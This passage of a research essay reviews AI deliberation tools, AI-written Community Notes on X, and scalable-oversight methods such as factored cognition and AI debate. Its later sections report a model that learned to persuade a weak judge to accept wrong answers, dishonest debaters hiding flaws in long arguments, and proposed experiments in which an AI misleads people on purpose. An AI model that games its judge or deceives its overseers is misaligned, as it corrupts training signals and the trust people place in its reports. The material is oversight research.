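| Gain in the index | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Diversity of views at the start | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Change in diversity | −1.2 | +0.3 |

The AI agents were about as polite and thorough as people, but they began with a third of the diversity and gained less than a third as much on the index. They did best on practical questions, such as what to do about a bridge, and sometimes got worse on ethical ones. In a small follow-up, Flechtner gave the agents different value profiles drawn from real participants. These agents' views started further apart than people's, but their scores on the index still didn't improve.

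These results count heavily against AI representatives like Habermolt's, but much less against the Habermas Machine, where people supply the opinions and criticisms. Flechtner himself accepts AI as a tool to support human reasoning. His point about what the DeepMind experiments measured still stands, and researchers could settle the question by calculating the index before and after people use the machine.

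Even a large gain wouldn't show that people had reached a better answer, because two people who share a false belief about AI inspections and favour the same policy would get a perfect score. To test for better judgment, researchers would also have to ask factual questions with known answers, and perhaps check whether each side could state the other's case accurately.

Some critics think agreement is the wrong goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be structured around consensus, and that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy. Tessler and colleagues answer that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion. That answer works well for an official who wants to understand a dispute, but less well if a minister then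 quotes the endorsement as support for a policy.

### What governments have done with the results

Governments have used Polis far more than they have used AI mediators. The most famous case is Taiwan's consultation on how to regulate Uber, which informed the country's rules on ride-hailing. But Polis was one of several tools in a longer process, so it is hard to say how much it contributed to the outcome. According to Participedia's *Polis* (2023), the platform's creators made its code open source after requests from the Taiwanese government in 2016. Gelauff also lists national or local governments in Finland, the Netherlands, the UK and the United States among the platform's users. In Austria, organisers ran five Polis conversations with more than 5,000 people alongside a national climate assembly in 2022 and passed the results to its members.

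The Austrian arrangement seems the most sensible use of Polis. The software gathered views from many more people than could attend, and a smaller group then had six weekends to examine them. This arrangement also doesn't rely on the software's groups to measure public opinion. Gelauff advises organisers to analyse the votes again after a conversation closes, which few ministries are likely to do without help. A language model could do it cheaply, though someone would still have to decide how many groups make sense.

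There is much less evidence on whether these exercises led to better laws. Civic technologists built Polis and governments adopted it without waiting for AI safety funders, so a grant for another such platform would probably add little. Funders could add more by paying researchers to follow some consultations through to the final decision and test what participants learned.

The AI company Anthropic has made the most direct use of Polis results in AI. It asked about 1,000 US adults to propose and vote on principles for a language model's behaviour. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) explains that the researchers found two opinion groups, ranked the statements by the same product of group estimates as in the example above, and used the top ones to write the principles for training a model. The researchers, not the participants, decided which statements meant the same thing, and merged them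 by hand so that an idea wouldn't gain extra weight because many people had proposed it.

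## AI-written Community Notes

Community Notes, the crowd-written corrections on the social network X, is the best-known use of bridging-based ranking, the method Polis uses to find statements that opposing groups accept. X uses it to decide which corrections to show under a post. AI systems have been able to write notes since September 2025, but people still rate them. X publishes the ratings, so outsiders can study how a reasoning tool performs in everyday use.

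### How X decides which notes to show

A contributor who thinks a post is misleading proposes a note, usually a sentence or two with links to sources. Other contributors rate it as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X doesn't count these ratings as votes. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe the core of the algorithm, which models each rating as

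predicted rating = general mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint factor × note's viewpoint factor)

The general mean is the average across all ratings, and the rater term measures how generously a person usually rates. The product of the two viewpoint factors is positive when the note suits the rater's outlook and negative when it doesn't. The note term is the approval that remains after the model accounts for the other terms. The software estimates all these numbers together, choosing values that bring the predictions close to the actual ratings. X shows a note to everyone only if its note term passes a threshold, typically 0.40.

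The software infers a rater's viewpoint factor from past ratings, without data on how the rater votes in elections. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that the factor still follows politics closely, with left-leaning raters below zero and right-leaning ones above.

Suppose 80 left-leaning raters (factor −1) and 20 right-leaning raters (factor +1) judge two notes on a post about AI licensing. The general mean is 0.2, every rater term is 0, and nobody chooses "somewhat helpful".

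| | Left: helpful | Right: helpful | All: helpful | Note term | Note's viewpoint factor | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 76 of 80 | 3 of 20 | 79% | 0.35 | −0.4 | No |
| Note B | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 70% | 0.50 | 0 | Yes |

Note A's average rating is 0.95 on the left and 0.15 on the right. A note term of 0.35 and a viewpoint factor of −0.4 fit both ratings, since 0.2 + 0.35 + 0.4 = 0.95 and 0.2 + 0.35 − 0.4 = 0.15. The viewpoint factor accounts for much of the left's high rating, so the note term is too low for the note to pass. Adding another thousand left-leaning raters with the same opinions would leave the note term at 0.35. Fewer raters like Note B, but it passes because both sides like it equally.

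X was showing only 7.9% of 1.85 million notes that contributors had written by January 2025, and 88.1% still needed more ratings.

### Testing an AI writer on the live platform

Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They used Grok 4 Fast to search the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5 mini to decide whether a post needed a note and write it. The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on about half of those posts. More than 42,000 contributors rated the notes, and AI-written notes carried a label. The table shows the average share of each note's ratings.

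| Raters | AI notes: helpful | Human notes: helpful | AI notes: not helpful | Human notes: not helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% | 18.0% | 28.7% |
| Centrist | 89.6% | 76.8% | 7.6% | 18.4% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% | 23.7% | 28.6% |

All three groups preferred the AI notes, yet X showed 13.1% of them, compared with 18.0% of the human notes. It also gave a smaller share of the AI notes a final verdict of "not helpful" (1.1% against 4.1%). The remaining notes got no verdict.

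Li and Bakker attribute much of this puzzle to timing. An AI writer could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write a note at any time. On posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came before the AI note. The AI notes ended up with a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. The algorithm penalises notes with few ratings by pulling their note terms towards zero.

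To see how this works, suppose the pull is as strong as five extra ratings that each imply a note term of zero. If equal numbers from each side rate note B, its term after n ratings is

note term = 0.5 × n / (n + 5)

After 10 ratings the term is 0.33 and the note stays hidden. The term passes 0.40 only after more than 20 ratings, even though raters like the note just as much throughout.

When Li and Bakker compared only notes with at least 30 ratings, the gap disappeared: X showed 27.9% of AI notes and 27.0% of human ones. The gap was also small for notes written within an hour of each other on the same post (21.6% against 22.8%). When they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes had a higher average note term (0.21 against 0.18), but the difference in how many would pass was not statistically significant.

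The AI's lead looks smaller in other comparisons than in the table. When one person rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note won 54% of the rest. When each post counted equally, the AI note had the higher platform score only 46% of the time, which was not clearly different from half. Raters seem to have found this writer's notes about as good as people's, which is still impressive for a cheap system built on models that are now well out of date.

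Raters were more likely to credit the AI notes with good sources and neutral language, but also more likely to call them unnecessary. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, the R Street Institute think tank's study of all AI writers from September 2025 to March 2026, found the same complaint. In one case, an AI writer correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke.

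R Street's headline figures show a much larger advantage for AI, with X showing 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. But R Street counted human notes on all posts, while Li and Bakker counted only those on posts that users had flagged often enough for an AI writer to see. On those posts, people's success rate was about twice as high. Much of the AI advantage in R Street's figures may therefore come from AI writers working on posts where notes are more likely to be shown.

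### How much AI writers have added

Columbia Journalism Review reported an early count in which eight AI accounts wrote 5–10% of the notes visible each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes, according to the news site Indicator.

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, September 2026) gives the fullest account of this growth and describes the programming interface that lets anyone connect an AI writer to X. All six authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X and the Grok models, so they are assessing their employer's product. They have published the code of the company's own AI writer, which makes some of their work easier to check.

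A new AI writer has to submit 50 trial notes, which software checks for working links, abuse and opinionated language. After that, its daily limit depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (notes shown − notes rated not helpful) / all notes

A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. The rule discourages developers from flooding volunteers with poor notes.

Miller and colleagues report that the total number of human and AI notes shown each day rose by 86% between the launch in September 2025 and September 2026. In June 2026, the company's own writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown, while using only 22% of contributors' ratings.

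They also found that 42% of posts with a shown note had no note from a person, not even a rejected one. They take this to mean that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. But without the AI notes, people might have written notes for some of these posts. Out of 100 posts with a shown note, at most 58 would have had one without AI if people had written none for the other 42, so AI would have raised coverage by at least 72%. If people would have written successful notes for half of the 42, the minimum gain falls to 27% (from 79 posts to 100).

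Some evidence suggests that AI notes mostly added to human notes rather than replacing them, at least at first. R Street found that people kept writing about 54,000–70,000 notes a month while AI output grew from 93 notes in September 2025 to 8,109 in February 2026. Indicator reported that the number of monthly active authors fell 8.4% in 2025, but AI writers were absent for most of that year.

Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of writing methods doesn't adjust for what each AI writer cost to run or which posts it could see. They also compared the company's writer with all the others as a single group, because one developer can run several accounts and change methods at any time. More seriously for anyone interested in truth, they judged notes by whether raters approved of them and didn't check whether the notes were accurate.

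### Whether notes change what people share or believe

Studies appear to conflict on whether Community Notes reduce sharing. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Slaughter and colleagues in which reposts fell by 46% after X attached a note, and another study in which notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 62%. But *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found no such reduction when the programme expanded, and suggested that notes arrived too late. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) says that one team of researchers had found both a large effect and no effect.

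Both kinds of result can be right, because one concerns posts that got a note and the other concerns all misleading posts. Suppose a post would get 10,000 reposts without a note, and a note appears after 7,500 of them. If the note cuts the remaining reposts by 46%, it prevents 1,150, or 11.5% of the total. If only one misleading post in ten gets such a note, reposts of misleading posts fall by about 1% overall, which a study of the whole platform could easily miss. If the note had appeared after 2,500 reposts, it would have prevented 34.5% of the post's total.

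*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu et al., 2025) cites an average delay of 26 hours for notes published up to January 2025. AI can write notes faster than people can, but its notes still wait for ratings. R Street found that the median time from writing to verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human notes. The slowest tenth of notes took about two days. The time AI saves comes before rating starts. In June 2026, the median age of posts when they reached the interface's most selective feed was about ten hours, compared with about three hours for the broadest feed. SpaceXAI's writer used the broadest feed, and it proposed a note first on 60% of the posts where both it and another writer proposed one.

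There is less evidence on whether notes change what people believe. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* describes an experiment in which people who saw notes were less likely than a control group to believe misleading information. Related news articles also reduced belief, and worked better than notes against negative rumours. These results suggest that a note can help someone judge the post it is attached to, but they don't show whether people who regularly read notes get better at spotting misleading posts without notes.

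Contributors get more practice than readers do, especially in Collaborative Notes, a newer version of the system that relies more on their judgment. Since February 2026, Grok has drafted some notes and revised them in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 versions up to early May. Human feedback made the notes more helpful, most of all when someone challenged a draft's main claim. But X showed these notes less often than notes written by people alone or AI alone, largely because too few contributors rated them.

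### What alignment research contributed

This case considerably supports the objection that reasoning tools are civic technology. The algorithm adapts a standard method for recommending films, the platform's own staff built the system, and volunteers supply the judgments. Meta, TikTok and Google adopted similar programmes without waiting for AI safety funders. FLF's fellows worked on early AI note writers, but SpaceXAI's AI note writer now produces more than half of the notes that X shows. A charity that paid for a slightly better writer today would mostly be competing with a company that has its own models and strong reasons to improve them.

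Ideas from alignment research have had some influence on the AI part of the system. Before the interface opened to AI writers, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De et al., 2025) proposed that both people and AI write notes but only people rate them. Three of its nine authors worked on Community Notes at X, and another, Michiel Bakker, had helped build the Habermas Machine. The paper also proposed adapting reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training models on people's preferences. A model would predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a draft, and the note term calculated from those predictions would be the reward for training the writer.

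SpaceXAI has since trained a version of Grok on data about which notes people found helpful. This resembles the proposal, but a company with millions of ratings might well have trained on them anyway.

Training of this kind also creates a familiar alignment problem. A writer rewarded for approval learns to produce whatever raters approve of, and they may approve a polished note with a false claim that they didn't check. Li and colleagues warn about this problem and expect it to get worse as models become better at assembling apparent evidence for almost anything. The reassuring evidence on accuracy dates from before AI writers joined the programme. Miller and colleagues cite a study from that period that found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate.

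One remedy that Li and colleagues suggest is debate, a method from research on scalable oversight. One AI would attack a note, checking its sources and looking for contrary evidence, while another defended it, and the rater would decide between them. Miller and colleagues describe several models that screen notes before raters see them, but no aid of this kind for raters. A platform that measures success by the number of notes shown has little reason to build one, because raters who catch more errors will approve fewer notes. Alignment researchers could build one instead. They could start by giving volunteers a mixture of sound notes and notes with planted errors, and measuring whether the debate helps them tell the two apart.

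### Manipulation

Bridging makes it harder for one side to win by numbers, but it doesn't make the system safe from organised groups. Selvam and colleagues, some of whom work for X, found that coordinated raters could fake agreement in the core algorithm. X has since added defences.

Blocking a good note may be easier than promoting a bad one. Truong and colleagues ran X's published algorithm on simulated raters and found that a minority of 5–20% could suppress helpful notes they targeted. Even without coordination, the system broke down completely when about 12% of raters consistently marked down notes that deserved to pass. X's software normally discounts raters who often disagree with the final verdicts, but enough of these raters will shift the verdicts. These are simulations of the core algorithm, so they can't show how often anyone succeeds in suppressing notes on the real platform.

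In the simulations, even with honest raters, the algorithm left more than 40% of genuinely helpful notes unpublished under every realistic rating pattern the researchers tried. In a smaller test where everyone rated every note, it missed only 1.3%. Much of the loss therefore probably comes from sparse and uneven ratings, which a large number of AI notes could make worse.

Another risk is that if a few AI writers produce most of the notes, the whole programme will tend to miss the posts that those writers all overlook. Raters can reject a slanted note, but that doesn't help when nobody has proposed a note. Suppose SpaceXAI's writer tended to overlook misleading posts that favoured the company. Human contributors and rival AI writers could still correct those posts, but only if enough of them stayed active.

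### When AI also judges the notes

Human ratings are now the main bottleneck, so an obvious next step is to have AI predict them. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes adding notes to misleading content across the whole internet. AI would write the notes, and classifiers would predict whether a broad range of readers would find each one helpful. A note could then appear without waiting for many people to rate it, and readers' actual reactions would be used to check the prediction. Forethought estimates that covering a tweet would cost about $0.01–$0.10, which is very little for a tweet with thousands of readers.

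Speed would make such notes more useful, but even an accurate classifier can pass many bad notes when most proposed notes are bad. Suppose people would approve 100 of every 1,000 proposed notes. A classifier that recognises 90% of the good ones and wrongly passes 5% of the rest would publish 90 good notes and 45 bad ones, so a third of the published notes would be bad. That share could be higher if developers trained the AI writers to get notes past the classifier, because the writers would learn to exploit its mistakes.

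AI already makes some of these judgments on X. SpaceXAI's writer uses one model to choose posts that are likely to earn a successful note and others to discard weak drafts. Another model checks each note's ratings every minute and can delete the note after as few as three ratings if it predicts the note will fail. Miller and colleagues argue that this saves volunteers' time, and the low share of ratings that the writer uses supports their claim. People still make the final decision to show a note, but software increasingly selects the notes they consider.

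A filter that only withholds notes does less damage than one that publishes them, but its mistakes are harder to see. When the software deletes a note after three ratings, nobody finds out whether the next twenty would have changed the outcome. X could estimate how often the filter is wrong by keeping a random sample of the notes marked for deletion and letting people finish rating them. If AI ever publishes notes by itself, X could have raters judge a random sample without seeing the classifier's predictions, and stop automatic publication on any topic where their judgments often differed from those predictions. That would take far fewer ratings than judging every note, but it would only work if enough people still checked sources for themselves.

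## Ought, Elicit and AI debate: helping people judge AI work

A volunteer on X who approves a false note can help teach the AI writer to produce more like it. Scalable oversight deals with the same problem for work much harder to check than a two-sentence correction. Oversight aids are the reasoning tools closest to alignment research in the narrow sense, because they help the person who judges the AI.

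In his essay for Forethought, Finnveden gives the example of an AI trained to predict share prices. Without such aids, its developers would see only the predicted prices, though the AI might have worked out a great deal about the world. If it were misaligned, it could use this knowledge against people who were unaware of it. Finnveden hopes people will be able to demand an argument broken into steps, spot-check some of the steps, and distrust claims that come without such an argument.

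### Splitting a question into parts

Ought, a nonprofit research lab, began by studying how people could divide up a hard question. Its guide for programmers, *Factored Cognition*, defines the term as splitting complex reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks. If people can check each task, they might be able to supervise a model whose work is too long or difficult for anyone to check as a whole.

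Suppose the official wants to know whether a company has good evidence that its model has no hidden abilities. One worker lists the tests in the company's risk report. Another reads the description of a single test and judges whether a model could pass it by holding back. A third finds out whether outsiders repeated the test. A fourth combines their answers, and nobody has to read all 186 pages of the report.

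This method's weakness is that small errors add up. If the conclusion depends on 20 answers and each worker is right 95% of the time, all 20 answers will be right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Giving each question to three people and taking the majority answer raises this to 86%, but only if their errors are independent.

Ought's experiments were slow to start. In a progress update, Ought (2018) reported only informal tests with one user at a time, and regretted building a graphical app before working out the ideas behind it. In an experiment published in January 2020, Ought wrote short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant judged one step of an argument without seeing the review or the other steps. Participants caught some of the invalid arguments, because arguments for false claims contained implausible steps. But they disagreed a lot about which steps were sound, which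 made the method unreliable even for short arguments.

This result was modest because one person could have judged the claims by reading the reviews. A commenter who followed the work didn't expect a small group to solve hard textbook exercises this way without additional tricks. Ought had been considering tricks such as having software split up the questions or reuse earlier answers.

### Supervising steps instead of results

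Factored cognition also led Ought to a view about how developers should train AI. Ought distinguishes process-based systems, in which people supervise reasoning steps they can understand, from outcome-based systems, in which they supervise only the results. A company training a model to advise on AI policy could reward the model whenever officials liked its advice, or it could have people check whether the model found the right studies, read them correctly and drew a conclusion that followed from them.

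In 2022, Ought gave several reasons for preferring to supervise the process rather than the outcome. Supervising the process works for questions whose outcomes arrive too late to train on, such as long-range forecasts. It also reduces a model's incentive to fool whoever scores the result. And Ought feared that the industry would find it hard to switch once it had built its systems around outcomes.

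AI companies have since relied heavily on outcome-based training in mathematics and programming, where its advantage is that a model can discover methods its supervisors wouldn't have thought of. Process supervision protects people only if the steps a model writes down are the ones that produced its answer.

### Elicit

Ought moved from factored cognition to forecasting tools, and then to Elicit, an AI research assistant that finds academic papers and extracts information from them. By then, Ought called itself a product-driven research lab and argued that building products was one of the best ways to have an impact on AI safety. Literature searches suited Ought's ideas because they divide naturally into steps that a user can check, such as choosing the relevant papers and finding each one's sample size. In 2023, Elicit left the nonprofit and became a public benefit corporation, which is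 legally committed to a public purpose as well as to profit.

Elicit also drew the capabilities objection. Some people in AI safety worried that a good research assistant would help the people building more powerful AI as much as anyone else, and that a successful product would attract more money to language models. Ought answered that process-based methods help most with work whose results are hard to measure, so it expected them to improve forecasting, policy and theoretical research more than the easily measured tasks at which AI was already advancing.

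This is a better defence of the method than of the product, because people designing more capable models can also use Elicit to search the literature. But the harm was probably small, since Elicit relied on language models that other companies were already improving. For the same reason, it is hard to argue that Elicit made AI much safer. AI companies now sell their own research assistants, so Elicit's users would probably have had something similar within a few years.

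### How a debate works

Factored cognition requires someone to find a good way to split up the question. AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, gives much of that job to the models. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do decides between them. The method rests on the assumption that it is harder to tell a convincing lie than to expose one. If that is true, training models to win debates should also train them to be honest.

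The debate format in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) shows how this could help the official. Suppose she wants to know whether outside evaluators tested the model a company released. One debater must argue that they did, and the other that they didn't. Both can read the company's report, but she sees only their arguments. The debaters write at the same time in each round, so they can respond only to arguments from earlier rounds. Software marks a quotation as verified if it matches the report exactly.

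1. The "yes" debater quotes a passage saying that evaluators spent three weeks testing the model in May. The "no" debater quotes another saying that training continued until 20 June. The software verifies both.
2. The "yes" debater replies that the June training changed only the model's writing style, but the software can't match the quotation offered as proof. The "no" debater points out that the May tests came before training ended, and quotes a footnote saying that the June training included new programming tasks.
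3. The "no" debater draws attention to the unverified quotation. The "yes" debater falls back on saying that the two versions were nearly identical.

The official answers "no" with 90% confidence. If she had heard only from an adviser arguing for "yes", she would have seen an accurate quotation about the May tests. She could have asked whether the company changed the model afterwards, but she would have had to think of the question herself. Khan and colleagues found that judges' most common mistake with a single adviser was failing to get the key quotations from an adviser who was wrong.

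A slightly different question would be much harder for her. If she asked whether the May tests were good enough to rule out hidden abilities in the released model, both debaters could quote accurately, and she would still have to judge the tests herself.

### Early experiments with hidden texts

The first tests with human judges, in 2022, used debates of one or two turns and found no significant benefit. Results improved when judges followed longer debates about a story they hadn't read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), people wrote the arguments. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

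Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models such as GPT-4 Turbo. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with a single adviser. People who saw only the question and the two possible answers were right 60% of the time. Letting judges question the debaters did not change accuracy, although it should have let them steer the debate towards whatever they were unsure about.

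The most encouraging result is that when Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive arguments, AI judges became more accurate after debates, though less accurate after hearing from a single adviser. A persuasive adviser who is wrong can mislead the judge, but in a debate, greater persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more than its opponent. If this holds for much stronger models, debate should become more useful as AI improves.

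These judges lacked information that a good quotation could supply. In many real cases, the overseer can see all the evidence and still can't tell what it means. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared how well weaker models judged after a debate, after hearing from a single adviser, and when answering directly. When the judge could see the same material as the debaters, debate wasn't consistently better than answering directly.

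Another team tried to create a larger gap in understanding by asking people who couldn't program to judge arguments about code. It abandoned the project after two small pilots. On easy questions, the models of the time argued for wrong answers too poorly to provide a real test, and on harder ones, both sides made too many mistakes.

### Debates about contested claims

More recent experiments come closer to the disputes that the public has to judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged claims, such as that homemade masks work less well than surgical ones, before and after hearing from AI advisers that could cite sources. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran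 tests with 507 people on little-known science and technology, such as mirror life, a hypothetical form of life built from mirror-image molecules.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers by human judges, first without help and then with it.

| Study | Subject | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | A story the judge hadn't read | 60 → 78 | 60 → 88 |
| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 claims | 61.4 → 60.0 | 63.2 → 70.1 |
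| Carro and colleagues | Little-known science and technology | 51.3 → 48.8 | 41.3 → 57.6 |

The 16-point gain in the last row probably overstates how much debate helps. The judges began below 50%, so guessing at random after the debate would have raised their score by almost nine points. In another part of the study, debate raised judges' accuracy from 52% to 63%, but this gain wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Both results still suggest that debate helps.

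In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate helped mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points each. It also made their confidence more accurate. Judges had a Brier score of 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after a single adviser, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. The published version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds tests on climate claims and puts debate's overall advantage at 4–10 points.

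### How honest the single adviser is

In all these comparisons, the single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. This is a sensible way to test protection against a dishonest AI, but it makes advisers look worse than most people would find them in everyday use. Rahman and colleagues' results make it possible to separate the two cases. Judges ended up right about 84% of the time when the adviser was right, and 37% of the time when it was wrong. If p is the chance that the adviser is right, and judges respond to it in the same way whatever its record, then

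accuracy with a single adviser = 0.84p + 0.37(1 − p)

This equals debate's 70% when p is about 0.7. With an adviser who is right 90% of the time, judges would score 79%, which is higher than with debate. Always following that adviser would give them 90%, but they would no longer be judging for themselves.

Debate is therefore most useful when the official has a particular reason to distrust her adviser, such as when she asks a company's model about the safety of that company's products. She probably doesn't need a debate to learn when a law takes effect.

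### Checking facts together

Instead of hearing two arguments, people can get evidence without any argument. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, and an AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time. The researchers ran the AI many times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often the runs agreed. On the 280 sentences where confidence was lowest, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time.

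Giving those 280 sentences to people therefore corrected about 30 more labels and raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%. The researchers then tested which kinds of AI help to give people on the hard sentences.

Search results and selected quotations worked best. They raised individuals' accuracy from 71% to 79% when the AI's verdict would have been right, and did not lower it when the verdict would have been wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 86% when the AI was right, but people also made more mistakes by following the AI when it was wrong, which cancelled the benefit. A majority vote of people who saw only the evidence was 91.3% accurate on the whole set.

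Jain and colleagues also showed some people two AI write-ups arguing for opposite verdicts. These people did no better than people without help, whether the AI's usual verdict was right or wrong, and may have ignored both write-ups. This was a weak version of debate because there were no rebuttals. But the result suggests that a developer can't turn a fact-checker into a good oversight aid just by adding a write-up that argues for the opposite verdict.

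Assistance helped less as people gained experience. In a later round, unaided individuals from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time, and the quotations no longer helped on the hard sentences. Showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made people less accurate. Combining the AI with unaided people was 90.3% accurate, so some of the earlier rise to 91.3% may have come from practice. An organisation that tests an oversight aid on new staff should test it again a few months later.

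### When debate fails

Hearing two arguments does little to help a judge who can't tell a sound argument from a fluent one. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether debate helps AI judges on programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five model pairings, the judge scored roughly 14–16 points higher with debate than when it heard only from the proposer. Debate made no significant difference in the other two.

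In the successful pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the others, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less of its own checking once it had a critique, repeating the critic's objection without testing it. Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique gave almost all the benefit and that further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. If this is also true for people, the official could save time by asking for one good criticism of a safety claim instead of a full debate.

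A dishonest debater can also hide a flaw in a long argument. If one step in 100 is wrong, its opponent may know that the conclusion is false without being able to locate the error, and a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 10% chance of including the wrong one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose a defence in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, and it resembles factored cognition. One model splits the claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. Their work is mathematical, so it leaves open whether people could judge such debates well.

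Training creates a further danger, because models learn whatever persuades the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. The judge assessed each solution eight times, and the model's reward was the fraction of those times the judge accepted it. Without a critic, the model learned to persuade the judge to accept wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell.

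The researchers then also trained the same model as a critic, with a reward of 1 minus the solver's reward. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without the critic and training on the true answers. This is good evidence that debate can protect a weak judge during training, at least in mathematics.

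But it worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words. Without the limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was wrong. People may have a similar weakness, since the human raters in Karvetski and colleagues' study mostly rewarded length. A word limit is a crude remedy, because some real errors take more than 150 words to explain.

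### Whether people are the right judges

Carro and colleagues also used AI models as judges, and debate helped them less reliably than it helped people. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Both models were still far more accurate after debate than the human judges (57.6%), probably because they already knew many of the facts. In Rahman and colleagues' study, AI judges given human-like profiles were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people.

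A company that wants accurate labels at low cost therefore has good reason to use AI judges. The best reason to keep people involved is that they can notice if the AI judges share a mistake or start to favour the model they are judging. To do this, people need enough skill to check a sample of cases, but they don't need to judge every one.

Google DeepMind has paid for some of this research, including the training experiment and the fact-checking study. AI companies would probably fund more without help from donors, because they need reliable training signals. They have less reason to find out whether the same methods help a voter or a civil servant. Such studies may not be expensive, since Carro and colleagues did their work with small grants and free access to Anthropic's models.

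### From trained overseers to the public

Khan and colleagues got their 88% with unusually good judges. They recruited 30 people, trained them over five weeks, and kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and explained their decisions best. Debate helped less in the studies by Rahman and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues, which recruited people online without comparable training. The debates also covered different subjects, so it isn't clear how much the training mattered. Researchers could find out by showing the same debates to trained and untrained judges.

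Organisations can also use judgments in ways that individuals can't. When Carro and colleagues kept only the judgments people made with at least 75% confidence, accuracy rose from 61% to 74%. A company can send the remaining cases to someone else, which a voter who is unsure about a referendum can't do. Combining several people's answers and weighting them by confidence gave 65% accuracy, the highest of any method they tried with people. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy.

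Time is another obstacle. Each session in Rahman and colleagues' study took about 11 minutes, so checking ten claims a day this way would take nearly two hours. That is reasonable for a paid overseer or an official making an important decision, but few people would do it while reading the news. For news readers, the quotations that helped Jain and colleagues' participants seem more practical.

Debates would benefit the public more if they improved people's judgment on questions beyond the one debated. Carro and colleagues tested this by showing people a debate on one claim and then asking about a related one. For example, people might read about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s and then answer a question about an accident in 2000. Participants were right 58.4% of the time, but the uncertainty range was 49% to 67%, so they may have been guessing. Even a clear improvement might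 only have shown that they had learned a fact relevant to both questions.

A company's overseers also know who built the debaters and can test them. The official may not. If both debaters are Claude and the question is about Anthropic's risk report, one company controls both sides. If Anthropic trained Claude to avoid mentioning a weakness in the report, neither debater would make the argument she most needs to hear. She could use a rival company's model as one of the debaters, which would help with bias but less with mistakes that both companies' models share.

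Finnveden warns that methods that work for technical questions, such as whether some code contains a hidden flaw, may not work for political ones, such as what would follow from an AI agreement between the United States and China. He suggests instructing an AI adviser to mislead people as subtly as it can about a forecast, and measuring how often they notice. If they are usually fooled, officials should assume that a scheming model could fool them too. He thinks such experiments are more urgent than many tests of AI alone, because researchers could run those tests later on models trained only on old data, but can't make people forget what has already happened.

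## Experiments on whether AI help leaves people better or worse at judging

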